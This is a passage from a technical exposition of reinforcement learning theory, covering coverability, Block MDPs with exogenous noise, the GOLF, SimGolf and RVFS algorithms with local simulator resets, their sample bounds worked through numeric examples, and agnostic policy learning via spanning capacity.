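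The user therefore has to compare predictions with rollouts at pairs outside the core set. In the two-dimensional example, suppose rollouts from the saved pairs (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) average 3 and 5. If we ignore the regulariser, the prediction for (0.8, 0.6) is 0.35 · 3 + 0.75 · 5 = 4.8. Now suppose rollouts of the same policy from a pair with that feature average 6. If each average comes from 2,500 rollouts with a standard deviation of 5, the standard errors are about 0.1. The difference of 1.2 is too large to be noise, so the policy's values are not linear in these features.

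It also helps to look for pairs with nearly identical features but clearly different average rewards under the same policy, because no choice of weights can fit both. If the learner keeps switching between policies without improving, the cause may be feature errors larger than the differences between actions. Requiring a larger margin before each change, as CAPI-QPI-Plan does, can stop the switching but cannot correct the values.

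Adding features can reduce the error, but the bound on queries grows as d². If every state-action pair has its own feature, the core set must contain every pair the learner encounters. A neural network can represent many more value functions without a separate feature for each pair, but extending core sets to nonlinear classes requires a different test of coverage.

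## General value functions: drawing several next states from one state

Core sets rely on fixed linear features, which neural networks lack. Mhammedi and colleagues point out that the learner should return to informative states but has to explore before it can tell which states those are. Their algorithm, SimGolf, returns to every state it visits and draws many next states from each, so it doesn't need to identify the informative ones first. It assumes only that the function class contains Q\* and that the environment has low coverability.

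### Coverability

Coverability limits how many substantially different places a learner can be surprised by. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, define it as

C = max over h, min over μ, max over π, x and a of d^π_h(x, a) / μ(x, a).

Here d^π_h(x, a) is the probability that policy π is in state x at step h and takes action a. For each step, μ is the distribution over state-action pairs that minimizes the largest ratio. If C is 4, μ gives every pair at least a quarter of the probability that any policy gives it. The learner does not need to know μ.

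Xie and colleagues prove that C also equals a sum that is easier to calculate:

C = max over h of Σ over (x, a) of [max over π of d^π_h(x, a)].

To cover every pair within a factor of C, μ must give each pair at least its highest reachable probability divided by C. Since μ's probabilities add up to 1, C must be at least the sum of the highest reachable probabilities over all pairs. Making μ proportional to these probabilities makes C equal to that sum.

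In the castle game, the player has four state-action pairs at step 2, two in the courtyard and two in the ditch. For each pair, some policy reaches it with certainty, so the sum is 4. At step 3, the only action is to collect the points. The highest probability of reaching each room is 1 for the kitchen and the cellar, and ½ for the vault and the corridor, so the sum is 3. The largest sum is 4, so C = 4.

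If the player sees each room as one of a million equally likely images, there are a million times as many pairs, but each is a million times less likely to be reached, so C is still 4. In the earlier example with 10 moves at each of 20 steps, where every sequence of moves leads to a different final state, C is at least 10^20, so the guarantees below are useless.

### Irrelevant detail in camera images

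The castle with a million images per room is a Block MDP. It has a small number S of hidden states, each of which produces many observations, and no two hidden states can produce the same observation. A decoder can therefore map each observation to its hidden state, but the learner does not know this decoder.

In an exogenous Block MDP, the images also contain something that changes over time regardless of the learner's actions. Suppose a robot arm sorts parts in front of a window, with traffic passing outside. The robot's actions affect the positions of the arm and the part, which make up the endogenous state. The traffic is the exogenous state. Each camera image depends on both states, but the rewards depend only on the endogenous state. The traffic is harder to ignore than random noise because it follows its own patterns, which a learner may mistake for effects of its actions.

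Xie and colleagues show that C is at most S · A in such an environment, where S counts only the endogenous states and A is the number of actions. With 10 relevant positions and 4 actions, C is at most 40, however many traffic scenes there are. The robot cannot influence the traffic, so the policy most likely to bring the arm to a given position is also the most likely to produce each image of that position. The probabilities of the traffic scenes add up to 1, so the sum over all images of a position is no larger than the sum for the position.

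Other standard measures of how hard an environment is to explore, such as Bellman rank, can be arbitrarily large here, which makes coverability attractive. But a learner still needs a way to tell good value functions from bad ones.

### Why one next state gives a misleading error

Q\* has no Bellman error, which means that it equals its own Bellman backup in every state. A natural way to test a candidate f is therefore to compare f(x, a) with

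y = r + max over a′ of f(x′, a′)

for the next state x′ that the learner observed, and to average the squared differences. This average is misleading when the next state is random.

In this example, a player repeatedly picks the lock in the castle and then collects the points. The table compares Q\* with a candidate whose values for both later rooms are wrong.

| | Q\* | Wrong candidate |
|---|---|---|
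| Value of picking the lock | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Value of the vault | 1 | 0.75 |
| Value of the corridor | 0 | 0.25 |
| True squared Bellman error, both steps | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Average squared difference, both steps | 0.25 | 0.125 |

For Q\*, the lock's value of 0.5 always differs from the observed outcome by 0.5, because the outcome is either 0 or 1. The squared difference is therefore 0.25 even though the prediction is perfect. The wrong candidate differs by only 0.25 both when the player picks the lock and when the player collects the points, so its total squared difference is 2 · 0.0625 = 0.125. More data will not help, because these are already the exact averages.

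*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains the bias with a standard identity, which holds for each state and action:

E[(f − y)²] = (f − E[y])² + Var(y).

The first term is the squared Bellman error. The second is the variance of the candidate's value estimate at the next state, which is lower for candidates that predict similar values for all possible next states.

Drawing two independent next states from the same state and action removes the bias. If they give y₁ and y₂, the product (f − y₁)(f − y₂) has an expected value of (f − E[y])². For Q\* at the lock, the product is 0.25 when both attempts end in the same room and −0.25 when they end in different rooms, so it averages zero. The need for a second draw is called the *double-sampling problem*. A player with a save in the courtyard can get the second draw by reloading. Recorded data rarely contain two outcomes from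 the same image, and *Statistical Complexity of Soft Bellman Residual Minimization* (2025) lists a simulator that returns both as the strongest data requirement among the methods it compares.

The problem disappears in deterministic environments, as *Bellman Residual Minimization for Control* (2026) notes, because every draw from the same state and action gives the same next state.

### How GOLF removes the variance online

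GOLF, an online algorithm from *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (2021), estimates the variance and subtracts it. It works as follows:

1. From the candidates it has not yet ruled out, take the one that predicts the highest value at the start. Play one episode, always choosing the action that this candidate rates highest.
2. For every candidate f and step h, add up the squared differences over all the data so far.
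3. Keep the values of f at step h + 1, but replace its values at step h with those of every function in the class in turn. Find the smallest total and subtract it from the total for f.
4. Rule out f if the result exceeds a threshold β at any step.

With enough data, the best replacement is the Bellman backup of f. Its squared differences consist only of the variance, so subtracting them from those of f leaves the true squared Bellman error. In the example, the estimated error of Q\* at the lock drops from 0.25 to 0. The wrong candidate's error also drops to 0 there, but it stays at 0.0625 where the player collects the points, provided the class contains the correct values for those rooms.

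The subtraction only works if the class contains the backup, which is why GOLF needs Bellman completeness. Take the incomplete class from the first section, where both members value the lock at 0.5 but one values the vault at 0.8. That candidate's backup at the lock is 0.4, so its squared Bellman error there is 0.01. Its average squared difference is 0.17, of which 0.16 is variance. No function in the class values the lock at 0.4, so the smallest average in the class is also 0.17, and the subtraction gives zero instead of 0.01. Without completeness, GOLF still keeps Q\* with high probability, but it may also keep wrong candidates indefinitely.

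A slightly incomplete class increases the average shortfall by only a limited amount. According to *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* (2024), if the class can represent every backup to within a typical error of η, the increase is about H · √C · η, ignoring logarithms. With H = 20, C = 40 and η = 0.001, the increase is about 0.13.

Alternatively, one can average the errors without squaring them, which introduces no variance term and requires only realizability. But positive and negative errors can then cancel, and Xie and colleagues show that coverability is not enough to control the resulting average.

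### Why coverability limits the search

When rewards in an episode total at most 1, Xie and colleagues prove that GOLF's average shortfall falls below ε after about

H² · C · log|Q| / ε²

episodes, ignoring other logarithmic factors. Here |Q| is the number of functions in the class.

As with UCB-VI, optimism means that an episode can fall far short of optimal only if it visits state-action pairs that earlier policies rarely visited. Here the shortfall is at most the sum of the chosen candidate's Bellman errors during the episode, and these errors are small on past data.

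The proof treats a pair as new until past policies' probabilities of visiting it add up to C times its share under μ. The shares add up to 1, so visits to new pairs add at most about 2C per step to the total error over the entire run. With C = 40, this is 80, however many images there are. Once a pair is no longer new, the past data limit its error, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality bounds the sum of these errors over N episodes by about √(C · β · N) per step.

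### SimGolf line by line

SimGolf uses optimism as GOLF does, but replaces GOLF's subtraction with several next states drawn from the same state. The user supplies the function class, the coverability C, a target error ε and an allowed failure probability δ.

1. Set the threshold β to 32 · log(2HN|Q|/δ), the number of episodes N to about H²Cβ/ε², and the number of draws K to 16N/β.
2. Start with every function in the class as a candidate.
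3. Choose the candidate g that predicts the highest average value over the starting states seen so far.
4. Play one episode, always taking the action that g rates highest.
5. For each of the H state-action pairs in this episode, reload the state and take the same action K times. Record the K rewards and next states.
6. For every candidate, average r + max over a′ of g(x′, a′) over the K draws. Compare this average with the candidate's prediction g(x, a), and square the difference.
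7. Add up these squares over all episodes so far, separately for each step. Rule out any candidate whose total exceeds β at some step.
8. Return to line 3 until N episodes are complete, then pick one of the N policies at random.

The learner uses the same K draws for every candidate function, so a larger class does not require separate experiments for each one. The final policy only has to evaluate g, so it can run without the simulator.

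SimGolf reloads only states from the current episode, so it doesn't need an archive of states from past episodes. Each extra draw of a next state takes only one transition, which matches the form of reset access that *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (2025) defines for Block MDPs.

### Where the fourth power comes from

Mhammedi and colleagues prove that SimGolf finds an ε-optimal policy with a total number of samples of order

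H⁵ · C² · log|Q| / ε⁴,

ignoring other logarithmic factors. GOLF's bound grows only as 1/ε².

The difference comes from the extra draws. Averaging K draws divides the variance by K but does not remove it. At the lock, the squared difference for Q\* is 0.25 with one draw and 0.0025 on average with 100. Over N episodes, this leftover variance adds up to about N/K. SimGolf has to keep the sum below β, which grows only logarithmically, or it would rule out Q\*. K must therefore grow in proportion to N:

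- N is of order H² · C · log|Q| / ε².
- K is of order N / log|Q|, or H² · C / ε².
- The learner makes K draws at each of H steps in N episodes, so the total is H · N · K.

Multiplying these gives the bound above, and ε² appears once in N and again in K.

Two draws per pair would remove the bias with far fewer reloads, but might not reduce the total number of draws. The products (f − y₁)(f − y₂) are correct on average but noisy, and their sum over N episodes fluctuates by about √(N · log|Q|). The threshold for rejecting candidates must allow for this fluctuation, so ruling out wrong ones takes more episodes. By the same argument, N must be of order H⁴C² log|Q|/ε⁴. With two extra draws at each of H steps, the total is again of order H⁵C² log|Q|/ε⁴. Mhammedi and colleagues leave open whether a better method can reduce it.

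The proof bounds each squared difference by 4, which is correct if rewards in an episode total at most 1, but the paper's setup allows totals up to H. Dividing all the rewards by H to fit the proof also divides ε by H, which would multiply the bound by H⁴.

### A polynomial number can be enormous

Take H = 20 steps, C = 40, ε = 0.1 and a class of a million functions, with total rewards between 0 and 1. The natural logarithm of a million is about 13.8. Without constants and the other logarithms, the formulas give:

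| | Order | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes (N) | H² · C · log\|Q\| / ε² | 22 million |
| Draws from each visited pair (K) | H² · C / ε² | 1.6 million |
| Visited pairs, counting repeats | H · N | 442 million |
| Total transitions | H⁵ · C² · log\|Q\| / ε⁴ | 7 · 10^14 |

A simulator that produces a million transitions per second would need about 22 years. Halving ε would multiply this by 16, to about 360 years. The constants in the algorithm's settings would multiply the time by another factor of several hundred.

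A million functions is also a tiny class by deep learning standards. A network with 100,000 weights of 32 bits each has up to 2^3,200,000 possible settings, so log|Q| is about 2.2 million and the total rises to about 10^20 transitions. This count is crude, since many settings give nearly the same function, but it shows how far the theorem's bound is from a usable number of transitions.

For the same million functions, GOLF's bound is 22 million episodes, or 442 million transitions. If there is good reason to believe the class is complete, online learning has a much better guarantee. SimGolf's theorem is useful when completeness is doubtful, because it doesn't assume completeness and its sample bound, though very large, is still finite.

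Computing time is also an obstacle, because line 3 searches all the remaining candidates for the most optimistic one, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently for general classes. Mhammedi and colleagues therefore also propose RVFS, which is feasible to compute but needs stronger assumptions.

### Using repeated draws as a test

A user can apply this idea to check a trained value network without running SimGolf. The user reloads saved states, takes the same action twice from each, and averages the products of the two errors. This estimates the network's mean squared Bellman error without including the variance from random transitions. If the products have a standard deviation of 0.25, then 10,000 pairs give a standard error of 0.0025. A mean squared error of 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1, would be four standard errors above zero.

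The saved states should come from several policies, because a network can be accurate on the states one policy visits and wrong on others. If reloads also restore the random number generator, the test will include the full variance again. SimGolf may rule out Q\* for the same reason.

With valid draws and suitable settings, SimGolf keeps Q\* with high probability if the class contains it. If the algorithm rules out every candidate, Q\* is therefore probably missing from the class. However, a wrong candidate can survive even when Q\* is missing, so a surviving candidate does not show that the class contains Q\*. Setting C too low is harder to notice. The algorithm then stops too early, and its guarantee no longer applies.

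### Learning despite a moving background

In an exogenous Block MDP, SimGolf needs a set Φ of candidate decoders that includes the correct one. The function class consists of every function that decodes the image with some member of Φ and looks up the value in a table of S · A entries. This class contains Q\* because the traffic affects neither the rewards nor how the arm moves.

The same class is also complete in an ordinary Block MDP. The next image depends only on the current hidden state and action, so the backup of any function does too, even one that uses a wrong decoder. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) describes a similar result for linear MDPs with unknown features. If the true features are on a list of candidates, the class of all functions that are linear in some candidate's features is complete.

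This argument fails when there is traffic. A wrong decoder might decode a passing lorry as a movement of the arm, so its values depend on whether a lorry is in view. The backup of a value function built on this decoder depends on whether a lorry is approaching now, which the correct decoder ignores and the other decoders may not represent. Xie and colleagues therefore call their online result for this problem a "luckiness" guarantee, which applies when the chosen class happens to be complete.

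SimGolf does not need completeness, and its bound becomes

H⁵ · S³ · A³ · log|Φ| / ε⁴.

The term C² contributes S²A², and the table of values contributes another factor of S · A. This was the first proof that a learner can solve general exogenous Block MDPs with polynomially many samples. With 10 positions, 4 actions, a million decoders and the same H and ε as before, the formula gives about 3 · 10^16 transitions, regardless of the number of traffic scenes.

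The saved state has to include the background traffic as well as the arm. If each reload starts the background at a random scene, the next images no longer follow the environment's true transition probabilities.

Resets are unnecessary for some versions of the problem. If the arm's movements are deterministic, an online learner can rely on fixed sequences of actions and avoid errors from decoding each image. *Learning a Fast Mixing Exogenous Block MDP using a Single Trajectory* (2024) presents an algorithm that learns the hidden dynamics from one unbroken run, provided that the movements are nearly deterministic and the background soon becomes nearly independent of its past. Another online method allows random movements but requires the relevant state to be a small subset of the observation's coordinates, which rules out most camera images.

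### The separation from online learning is a conjecture

Mhammedi and colleagues conjecture that no online learner can succeed with polynomially many samples when the only assumptions are that the class contains Q\* and that coverability is low. If they are right, SimGolf's proven guarantee would imply that local simulator access saves more than a polynomial factor in this setting too. No proof or refutation of the conjecture appears to have been published as of December 2026.

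The conjecture rests on an analogy with offline learning. *Error-Guided Bellman Calibration for Semi-Offline Value Estimation* (2026) summarises a 2022 theorem by Dylan Foster and co-authors, which shows that a learner with a fixed dataset can fail even when its class is realizable and the data cover all policies well. Neither this learner nor an online learner can get a second next state from the same image.

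An online learner has a considerable advantage over an offline one because it can choose its next action. In *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove that offline learning can fail even with completeness if the data cover only the optimal policy well. In their basic example, two first moves lead through large groups of rooms to two different final rooms. The recorded action earns the full reward in one final room, but the other requires an action missing from the data. Because the data consist of separate transitions, the learner struggles to work out which final room each first move leads to. An online learner could find out in a few episodes by playing to the end and trying the available actions, so this result does not settle the conjecture.

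Recent online work still assumes more than realizability. Both *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) and *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) combine coverability with Bellman completeness. Mhammedi and colleagues list two other assumptions that make online learning possible under low coverability. The learner can have a class of models that includes the true environment, or a class of functions that includes certain ratios between policies' state-action distributions. If either assumption is justified, a polynomial guarantee does not require resets.

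Any proof of the conjecture will also have to rely on random transitions or rewards. If both are deterministic, one draw gives the exact Bellman error, so SimGolf can run with K = 1 and no reloads. Its argument then gives an online guarantee of about H²C log|Q|/ε² episodes without requiring completeness or a second draw.

SimGolf also needs a class of value functions. A generative model is not enough for a learner that has only candidate policies, and Li shows that this earlier result holds even when coverability is low.

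## General value functions with feasible computation: recursive search

SimGolf must search for the most optimistic remaining function before every episode, and nobody knows how to do this efficiently for general function classes. Mhammedi and colleagues note that a 2018 paper proved barriers to some forms of this search.

The second algorithm, RVFS, estimates values from rollouts, starting with the last step, and does not use optimism. It returns to saved states to check whether the estimates still hold in the states the current policy reaches. The main computations are a least-squares regression and a search for functions that fit the same data but disagree elsewhere. Both are provably efficient when values are linear in known features, and with neural networks one can attempt both by gradient descent. However, RVFS needs stronger assumptions than SimGolf and has a much larger sample bound.

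### Pushforward coverability

Coverability limits how widely whole policies can spread over the environment. Pushforward coverability limits how widely single transitions can spread:

C_push = max over h, min over μ, max over x, a and x′ of P(x′ | x, a) / μ(x′).

Here x is a state at step h − 1, x′ is a state at step h, and μ is a distribution over the states at step h. As with coverability, the learner does not need to know μ, and C_push equals a sum over next states x′, where each term is the highest probability with which any single state and action leads to x′.

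In the castle game, one move always leads to the courtyard and another always leads to the ditch, so the sum for step 2 is 2. At step 3, the kitchen and the cellar contribute 1 each, and the vault and the corridor ½ each, so the sum is 3 and C_push is 3. It stays at 3 even if each room appears as a million different images, because such observations do not change the coefficient, as *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* shows.

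*Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* (2024) notes that coverability is at most A · C_push, where A is the number of actions and C_push is pushforward coverability. The factor A appears because pushforward coverability concerns only states. In the castle game, this bound is 6 and the actual coverability is 4.

The reverse does not hold, because C_push can be far larger than coverability. In the example of the robot arm in front of a window, the arm has 10 relevant positions and coverability is at most 40. If the window shows a million traffic scenes that repeat in a fixed order, each scene is certain to follow the one before it, so C_push is at least a million. If each scene were instead independent of the last, C_push would be at most 10.

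Low pushforward coverability means a small sample of states can represent a huge environment. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that about C_push/ε² observations per step, ignoring logarithmic factors, are enough to build a small model in which candidate policies have nearly their true values. However, their construction draws these observations from the covering distributions μ, which the learner doesn't have, so RVFS has to find useful states by exploring.

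### Two sets of assumptions

RVFS estimates state values V instead of action values Q. It works under either of two sets of assumptions:

- **With a gap.** The function class contains V\*, a separate set of candidate policies contains π\*, and in every state the best action is better than any other by more than Δ.
- **Without a gap.** The function class contains V^π for every policy π. For every π, the candidate set also contains the policy that picks the best first action when π takes over afterwards.

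The assumptions about the gap and about the values of every policy play the same roles here as in the linear case. The assumption about policy values can be weakened to cover only near-optimal policies.

| | SimGolf | RVFS |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | Low coverability C | Low pushforward coverability C_push |
| Function class | Contains Q\* | One of the two sets above |
| Samples, ignoring logarithms | H⁵ · C² · log\|Q\| / ε⁴ | C_push⁸ · H²³ · A / ε¹³ |
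| Hardest computation | Find the most optimistic function that fits | Find how far functions that fit can disagree |

The RVFS bound counts episodes, including partial ones, and allows a reward of up to 1 at every step. For the castle game with ε = 0.1, the bound is about 10^28 episodes. Halving ε multiplies it by 8,192, and doubling the horizon multiplies it by 8 million.

The gap Δ does not appear in the bound, but the theorem requires ε to be at most 6HΔ. When the gap is very small, the user therefore has to set ε smaller than the task needs, and the bound grows with the thirteenth power of 1/ε.

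According to Mhammedi and colleagues, neither set of assumptions was known to be enough for an online learner. *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability* gives an online exploration method for low pushforward coverability, but that method also has to optimise over a class of weight functions, which describe ratios between state distributions.

### A run through the castle game

For each step, RVFS keeps a value estimate and a set of saved state-action pairs from the step before. It also keeps track of the *candidates*, which are all the functions in the class that nearly agree with the estimate on states drawn from the saved pairs. (The program never has to list them.)

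To choose an action, the learner tries each one many times from the current state, averages the reward plus the estimated value of the next state, and picks the action with the highest average. To test a state and action, it samples next states in the same way and computes the largest difference between any candidate value function's average over those states and the estimate's average. The test fails if this difference exceeds roughly ε.

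Suppose the function class can distinguish each room from the others and allows it any value from 0 to 1. The first estimates are arbitrary and happen to favour the ditch.

1. The learner plays from the gate and goes right. In the ditch it tests the first move, which leads to the cellar. There are no data yet, so the candidates disagree about the cellar and the test fails. The learner saves this pair.
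2. It reloads the ditch, repeats the move and collects 0.55 points each time. It fits the estimate for the last step, and every remaining candidate now puts the cellar near 0.55.
3. It starts again from the gate. Both moves in the ditch now pass, since both lead to the cellar. Next it tests going left at the gate. The candidates disagree about the value of the courtyard, so it saves the pair (gate, left).
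4. Before it can measure the courtyard's value, it has to know that its later estimates are right there. It plays on from (gate, left) and tests both moves in the courtyard. The door fails, because no data cover the kitchen, and then the lock fails, because none cover the vault or the corridor. After each failure the learner saves the pair and refits the last step.
5. All tests from the courtyard now pass. The learner plays on from there, takes the door and records a value of 0.6.
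6. Back at the gate, the test of going right fails because no data cover the ditch's value at step 2. The learner saves (gate, right), repeats its checks from both saved moves and records 0.55 for the ditch.
7. The policy now prefers left. Rollouts from the gate pass through the courtyard, where every test passes. The learner measures the value of the gate itself, 0.6, and stops.

The recursion happens in step 4, where fitting one time step makes the algorithm call itself on a later one. The run saves five pairs after the start. A more restrictive class would need fewer saved pairs. If every function in the class valued the kitchen exactly 0.05 higher than the cellar, measuring the cellar's value would also determine the kitchen's, and the door would pass without the algorithm saving a pair.

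### Detecting distribution shift

When a policy changes at an early step, it reaches different states later (*distribution shift*), and estimates fitted to the old states may be wrong there. In the example, the learner needs information about the vault when it considers going left, but data from the ditch provide none.

The test detects this without using any true values. If the class contains the right function and there are enough data, the right function is one of the candidates, so when every candidate agrees with the estimate, the right function does too. The learner also tests every action in the states it reaches, including actions its policy would not take. It therefore detects untried actions without assuming they are good, so RVFS does not need optimism.

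The tests cannot go on failing forever. A failure means that some candidate matches the estimate on the next states of all earlier pairs but differs from it on the next states of the new pair. The new pair must therefore lead largely to states that earlier pairs rarely led to. Since a single μ covers every transition to within a factor of C_push, this can happen only so often. Mhammedi and colleagues prove a limit of about

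8 · C_push · H / ε

saved pairs per step. In the castle game with ε = 0.1, the limit is 720, although no step has more than four pairs to save.

Ordinary coverability is not enough for this argument because RVFS saves single pairs rather than whole policies. In the traffic example above, all the next images from one saved image show the same scene, so a million scenes could require a million saves, even though no policy affects the traffic.

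### Extracting a policy that runs without the simulator

Like TensorPlan's policy, the one that RVFS learns needs the simulator to choose actions. Mhammedi and colleagues remove this need with behaviour cloning, a simple form of imitation learning. They run the simulator-dependent policy for about

16H² · log(|Π|/δ) / ε

episodes, record each state and the chosen action, and select the policy in Π that disagrees with the fewest recorded actions. For H = 20, ε = 1, a million candidate policies and δ = 0.05, this is about 108,000 episodes.

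The set Π has to contain a good imitation of the RVFS policy. With a gap, that policy nearly always takes the optimal action, so Π only needs to contain π\*. Without a gap, it may take any of several near-optimal actions, so the second set of assumptions requires much more of Π.

Cloning itself takes few resources, but it requires RVFS to run at an accuracy of ε/(48H), because after one wrong action the cloned policy may be in a state that the recordings never covered and lose all the remaining reward, up to H.

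The sample bound follows from multiplying the nested loops. Write M for the limit on saved pairs, which is of order C_push · H/ε, and leave out constants and logarithms:

- Each of the H steps may need M refits, and each refit uses up to M pairs, which gives M² · H.
- From each pair, the learner draws M²/ε next states.
- It measures the value of each next state with M⁴/ε² rollouts.
- In each rollout, it tries A actions at up to H steps, with 1/ε² draws for each.

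The product is M⁸ · H² · A / ε⁵, or C_push⁸ · H¹⁰ · A / ε¹³. The cloned policy requires replacing ε by ε/H, which multiplies this by H¹³ and gives the H²³ in the theorem. Thirteen of the 23 factors of H therefore come from requiring a policy that runs without the simulator. Someone who can keep the simulator during use gets a much better bound and doesn't need a set of candidate policies.

A variant of RVFS handles moving backgrounds without requiring a gap, if consecutive background scenes are only weakly correlated. If no pair of consecutive scenes is more than C_exo times as likely as it would be if the scenes were independent, then C_push is at most C_exo · S · A, where S is the number of relevant hidden states. The variant rounds its action values to multiples of ε, with a random offset, before comparing them. This usually prevents tiny estimation errors that depend on the background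 from changing the chosen action. The rounding fails for some offsets, so the user runs the algorithm several times and keeps the best policy. The sample bound is C_exo⁸ · S⁸ · H³⁶ · A⁹ / ε²⁶, again ignoring logarithms. This result was the first proof that any method could learn such environments with both polynomially many samples and feasible computation when the relevant state moves at random.

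### Comparison with tree search

Monte Carlo tree search also returns to states and tries different continuations, building a tree of possible futures from the current position. At each branch, it favors moves that have done well so far and moves it has rarely tried. AlphaZero adds a neural network that estimates the value of a position, so the search does not have to play every line to the end. RVFS likewise combines reloaded states with a learned value function.

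The methods differ in how they decide where to search. Tree search chooses among branches using visit counts and average values, as a bandit algorithm would. Mhammedi and colleagues point out that these rules are not designed for distribution shift, where an early action has effects that show up only much later. AlphaZero's network may be wrong in positions unlike those it trained on, and its search does not explicitly test for this. RVFS does, and it refits its estimates before relying on them.

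This matters most in random environments with rich observations. If a move leads to a new camera image every time, a search tree rarely visits the same node twice, so its visit counts carry little information. RVFS pools data from all images through its value function, and its guarantee depends on C_push instead of the number of images.

The guarantee is of little use in the games AlphaZero is known for. When every move has a fixed result, each reachable position adds 1 to the sum for C_push, so C_push equals the number of positions possible at a given move. For Go, this number is astronomical. Mhammedi and colleagues also report no experiments with RVFS, whereas tree search has a long record of practical success. I think adding the test to existing search programs could turn out to be more useful than running the full algorithm.

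### How much regression a learner needs

The disagreement test is harder than ordinary regression because it requires finding the largest possible change in a function's predictions on new states, subject to a limit on its error on old ones. Mhammedi and colleagues expect that repeated regressions could solve it, but they have not shown this for general function classes.

In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Dhruv Rohatgi and Dylan Foster study how little computation a learner needs in Block MDPs. The learner must find a set of policies that together reach each hidden state with nearly the highest possible probability. It can call a regression routine as a black box, or *oracle*, and they ask which kind of oracle it needs.

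In *one-context regression*, the input is a single image, and the average label depends only on its hidden state. An example is predicting the points in a room from a picture of it. In *two-context regression*, the input is a pair of images, and the average label depends on both hidden states. An example is predicting whether the second image followed the first or came from a different episode.

| Access | Regression that is enough | Regression that any method needs |
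|---|---|---|
| Online | Two-context | Two-context |
| Local simulator | One-context | One-context, with noiseless labels |

The lower bounds require a mild technical condition on the set of possible decoders. An earlier paper showed, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that one-context regression is not always enough for online learning. Together, these results are strong evidence that resets can make exploration computationally easier, even where an online learner needs only polynomially many samples.

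The local-simulator algorithm PCR trains a classifier that needs only one image as input. Suppose the learner has saved one image of the courtyard and one of the ditch, and each allows two moves. It repeatedly picks one of the four image-move combinations at random, loads the image and makes the move. It then trains the classifier to tell from the next image which combination produced it. An online learner may never see the same courtyard image again, so it has to give the classifier the earlier image as well.

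For a picture of the kitchen, the right answer is always the courtyard door. For a picture of the cellar, it is either move in the ditch, with equal probability. All pictures of the same room get the same answer, so the learner can group them without knowing the decoder. It then learns a policy for each group by rewarding itself for reaching that group. The vault and the corridor also get the same answer, since both can be reached only by picking the lock. This does no harm, because the same policy is best for reaching either.

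PCR needs a weaker oracle than RVFS but works only in Block MDPs, while RVFS works wherever pushforward coverability is low and its other assumptions hold. Rohatgi and Foster also show that the weaker oracle has limits in environments where the next observation may depend directly on the current hidden state, not only on the next hidden state. Even when regression is easy in such an environment, exploring it with resets can be as hard as breaking a lattice-based cryptographic assumption. It is still open whether a learner in these environments needs something as strong as the RVFS test.

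### When the saved set keeps growing

When a run goes well, the number of saved pairs rises quickly and then levels off. Each failed test adds a pair and makes the learner refit several steps, so if the number keeps growing, the learner keeps refitting and makes little progress towards a final policy.

If the number of saved pairs grows beyond the limit, C_push is probably larger than the user assumed, or the draws are faulty. For example, if a reload also restores the random number generator, the learner has to save a separate pair for every state it wants to learn about. A function class that lacks V\* is an unlikely cause, because the limit holds for any function class.

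In practice, the user will run far fewer draws than the theorem requires, so noise alone can make tests fail. The saved states help distinguish noise from a problem with C_push. If the learner keeps saving pairs that are almost identical to earlier ones, it probably needs more draws per pair. If the new states differ from the old ones mainly in the background, C_push is probably the problem. Where the simulator can hold the background still, a short run with it frozen will show which cause is responsible.

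If the class instead lacks the right values, the candidates may all agree with one another and all be wrong. Every test then passes, and the algorithm stops on time with a poor policy. A pass is even weaker evidence with a neural network, because gradient descent may have missed the function that disagrees most. The user should therefore compare predictions with rollouts, as in the linear case.

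## When only a set of candidate policies is known

SimGolf and RVFS need a class of functions that contains the right values. Such a class can be hard to supply even when good behaviour is easy to describe. "Steer towards the middle of the lane" is a short rule, but the total reward it earns from a given camera image depends on the traffic, the weather and the rest of the route. *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that has only a set Π of candidate policies and tries to do nearly as well as the best of them. This is called *agnostic* policy learning because Π need not contain the optimal policy.

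### Three expensive ways to compare policies

Of the crude methods from the first section, testing every candidate separately takes about |Π|/ε² episodes, and learning a full table takes about H · S · A/ε² when total rewards lie between 0 and 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. Neither is practical when the candidates are the settings of a neural network and the states are camera images.

The remaining method, importance weighting, uses the same data for every candidate. The learner records episodes in which it plays random actions. An episode counts towards a policy if the policy would have chosen the same action in every state visited, which happens with probability 1/A^H. To estimate the policy's value, the learner adds up the rewards of the matching episodes, multiplies by A^H and divides by the total number of episodes. This estimate is correct on average for every candidate, and because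 the candidates share data, the number of episodes needed grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates. But few episodes match any given policy, about one in a million with two actions and 20 steps, so the method needs on the order of A^H · log|Π|/ε² episodes.

### Spanning capacity

Many sets of policies are much easier to search than these sample requirements suggest. Jia and colleagues measure the difficulty of searching a set Π by its *spanning capacity*. This is the largest number of different state-action pairs that the policies in Π can together reach at a single step, in any deterministic environment with the given states, actions and horizon. Each policy follows a single path in such an environment, so it reaches one pair at each step. The spanning capacity depends only on Π and never exceeds A^H, |Π| or S · A.

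Suppose a machine has a default action and an override, and each candidate policy uses the override in exactly one state. With H = 20 steps and a million possible states at each step, there are 20 million candidates. In a deterministic environment, each candidate follows the same default path unless it reaches its override state, and after overriding it takes only default actions. Candidates can leave the default path at only 20 places, so together they reach at most 21 state-action pairs at the last step. The capacity is therefore H + 1 = 21. Allowing each policy two overrides raises it to at most 2H² = 800.

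Threshold rules look just as simple but have exponential capacity. Let each state show a number from 1 to 8, and let each candidate play "high" if the number is at least its own threshold and "low" otherwise. An environment can separate the eight thresholds as in a guessing game:

- The first state shows 4. Thresholds 1 to 4 play high and thresholds 5 to 8 play low.
- The next state shows 2 to the players who went high and 6 to those who went low, which splits each group in half again.
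- The third state shows 1, 3, 5 or 7, and every candidate ends up at a different state-action pair.

Three steps give 8 pairs, and 30 steps give about a billion if there are enough thresholds. Li notes that linear policies include threshold rules even with only two features, so their capacity is also exponential. The same is true of any neural network that can represent such rules.

### One tree for all the candidates

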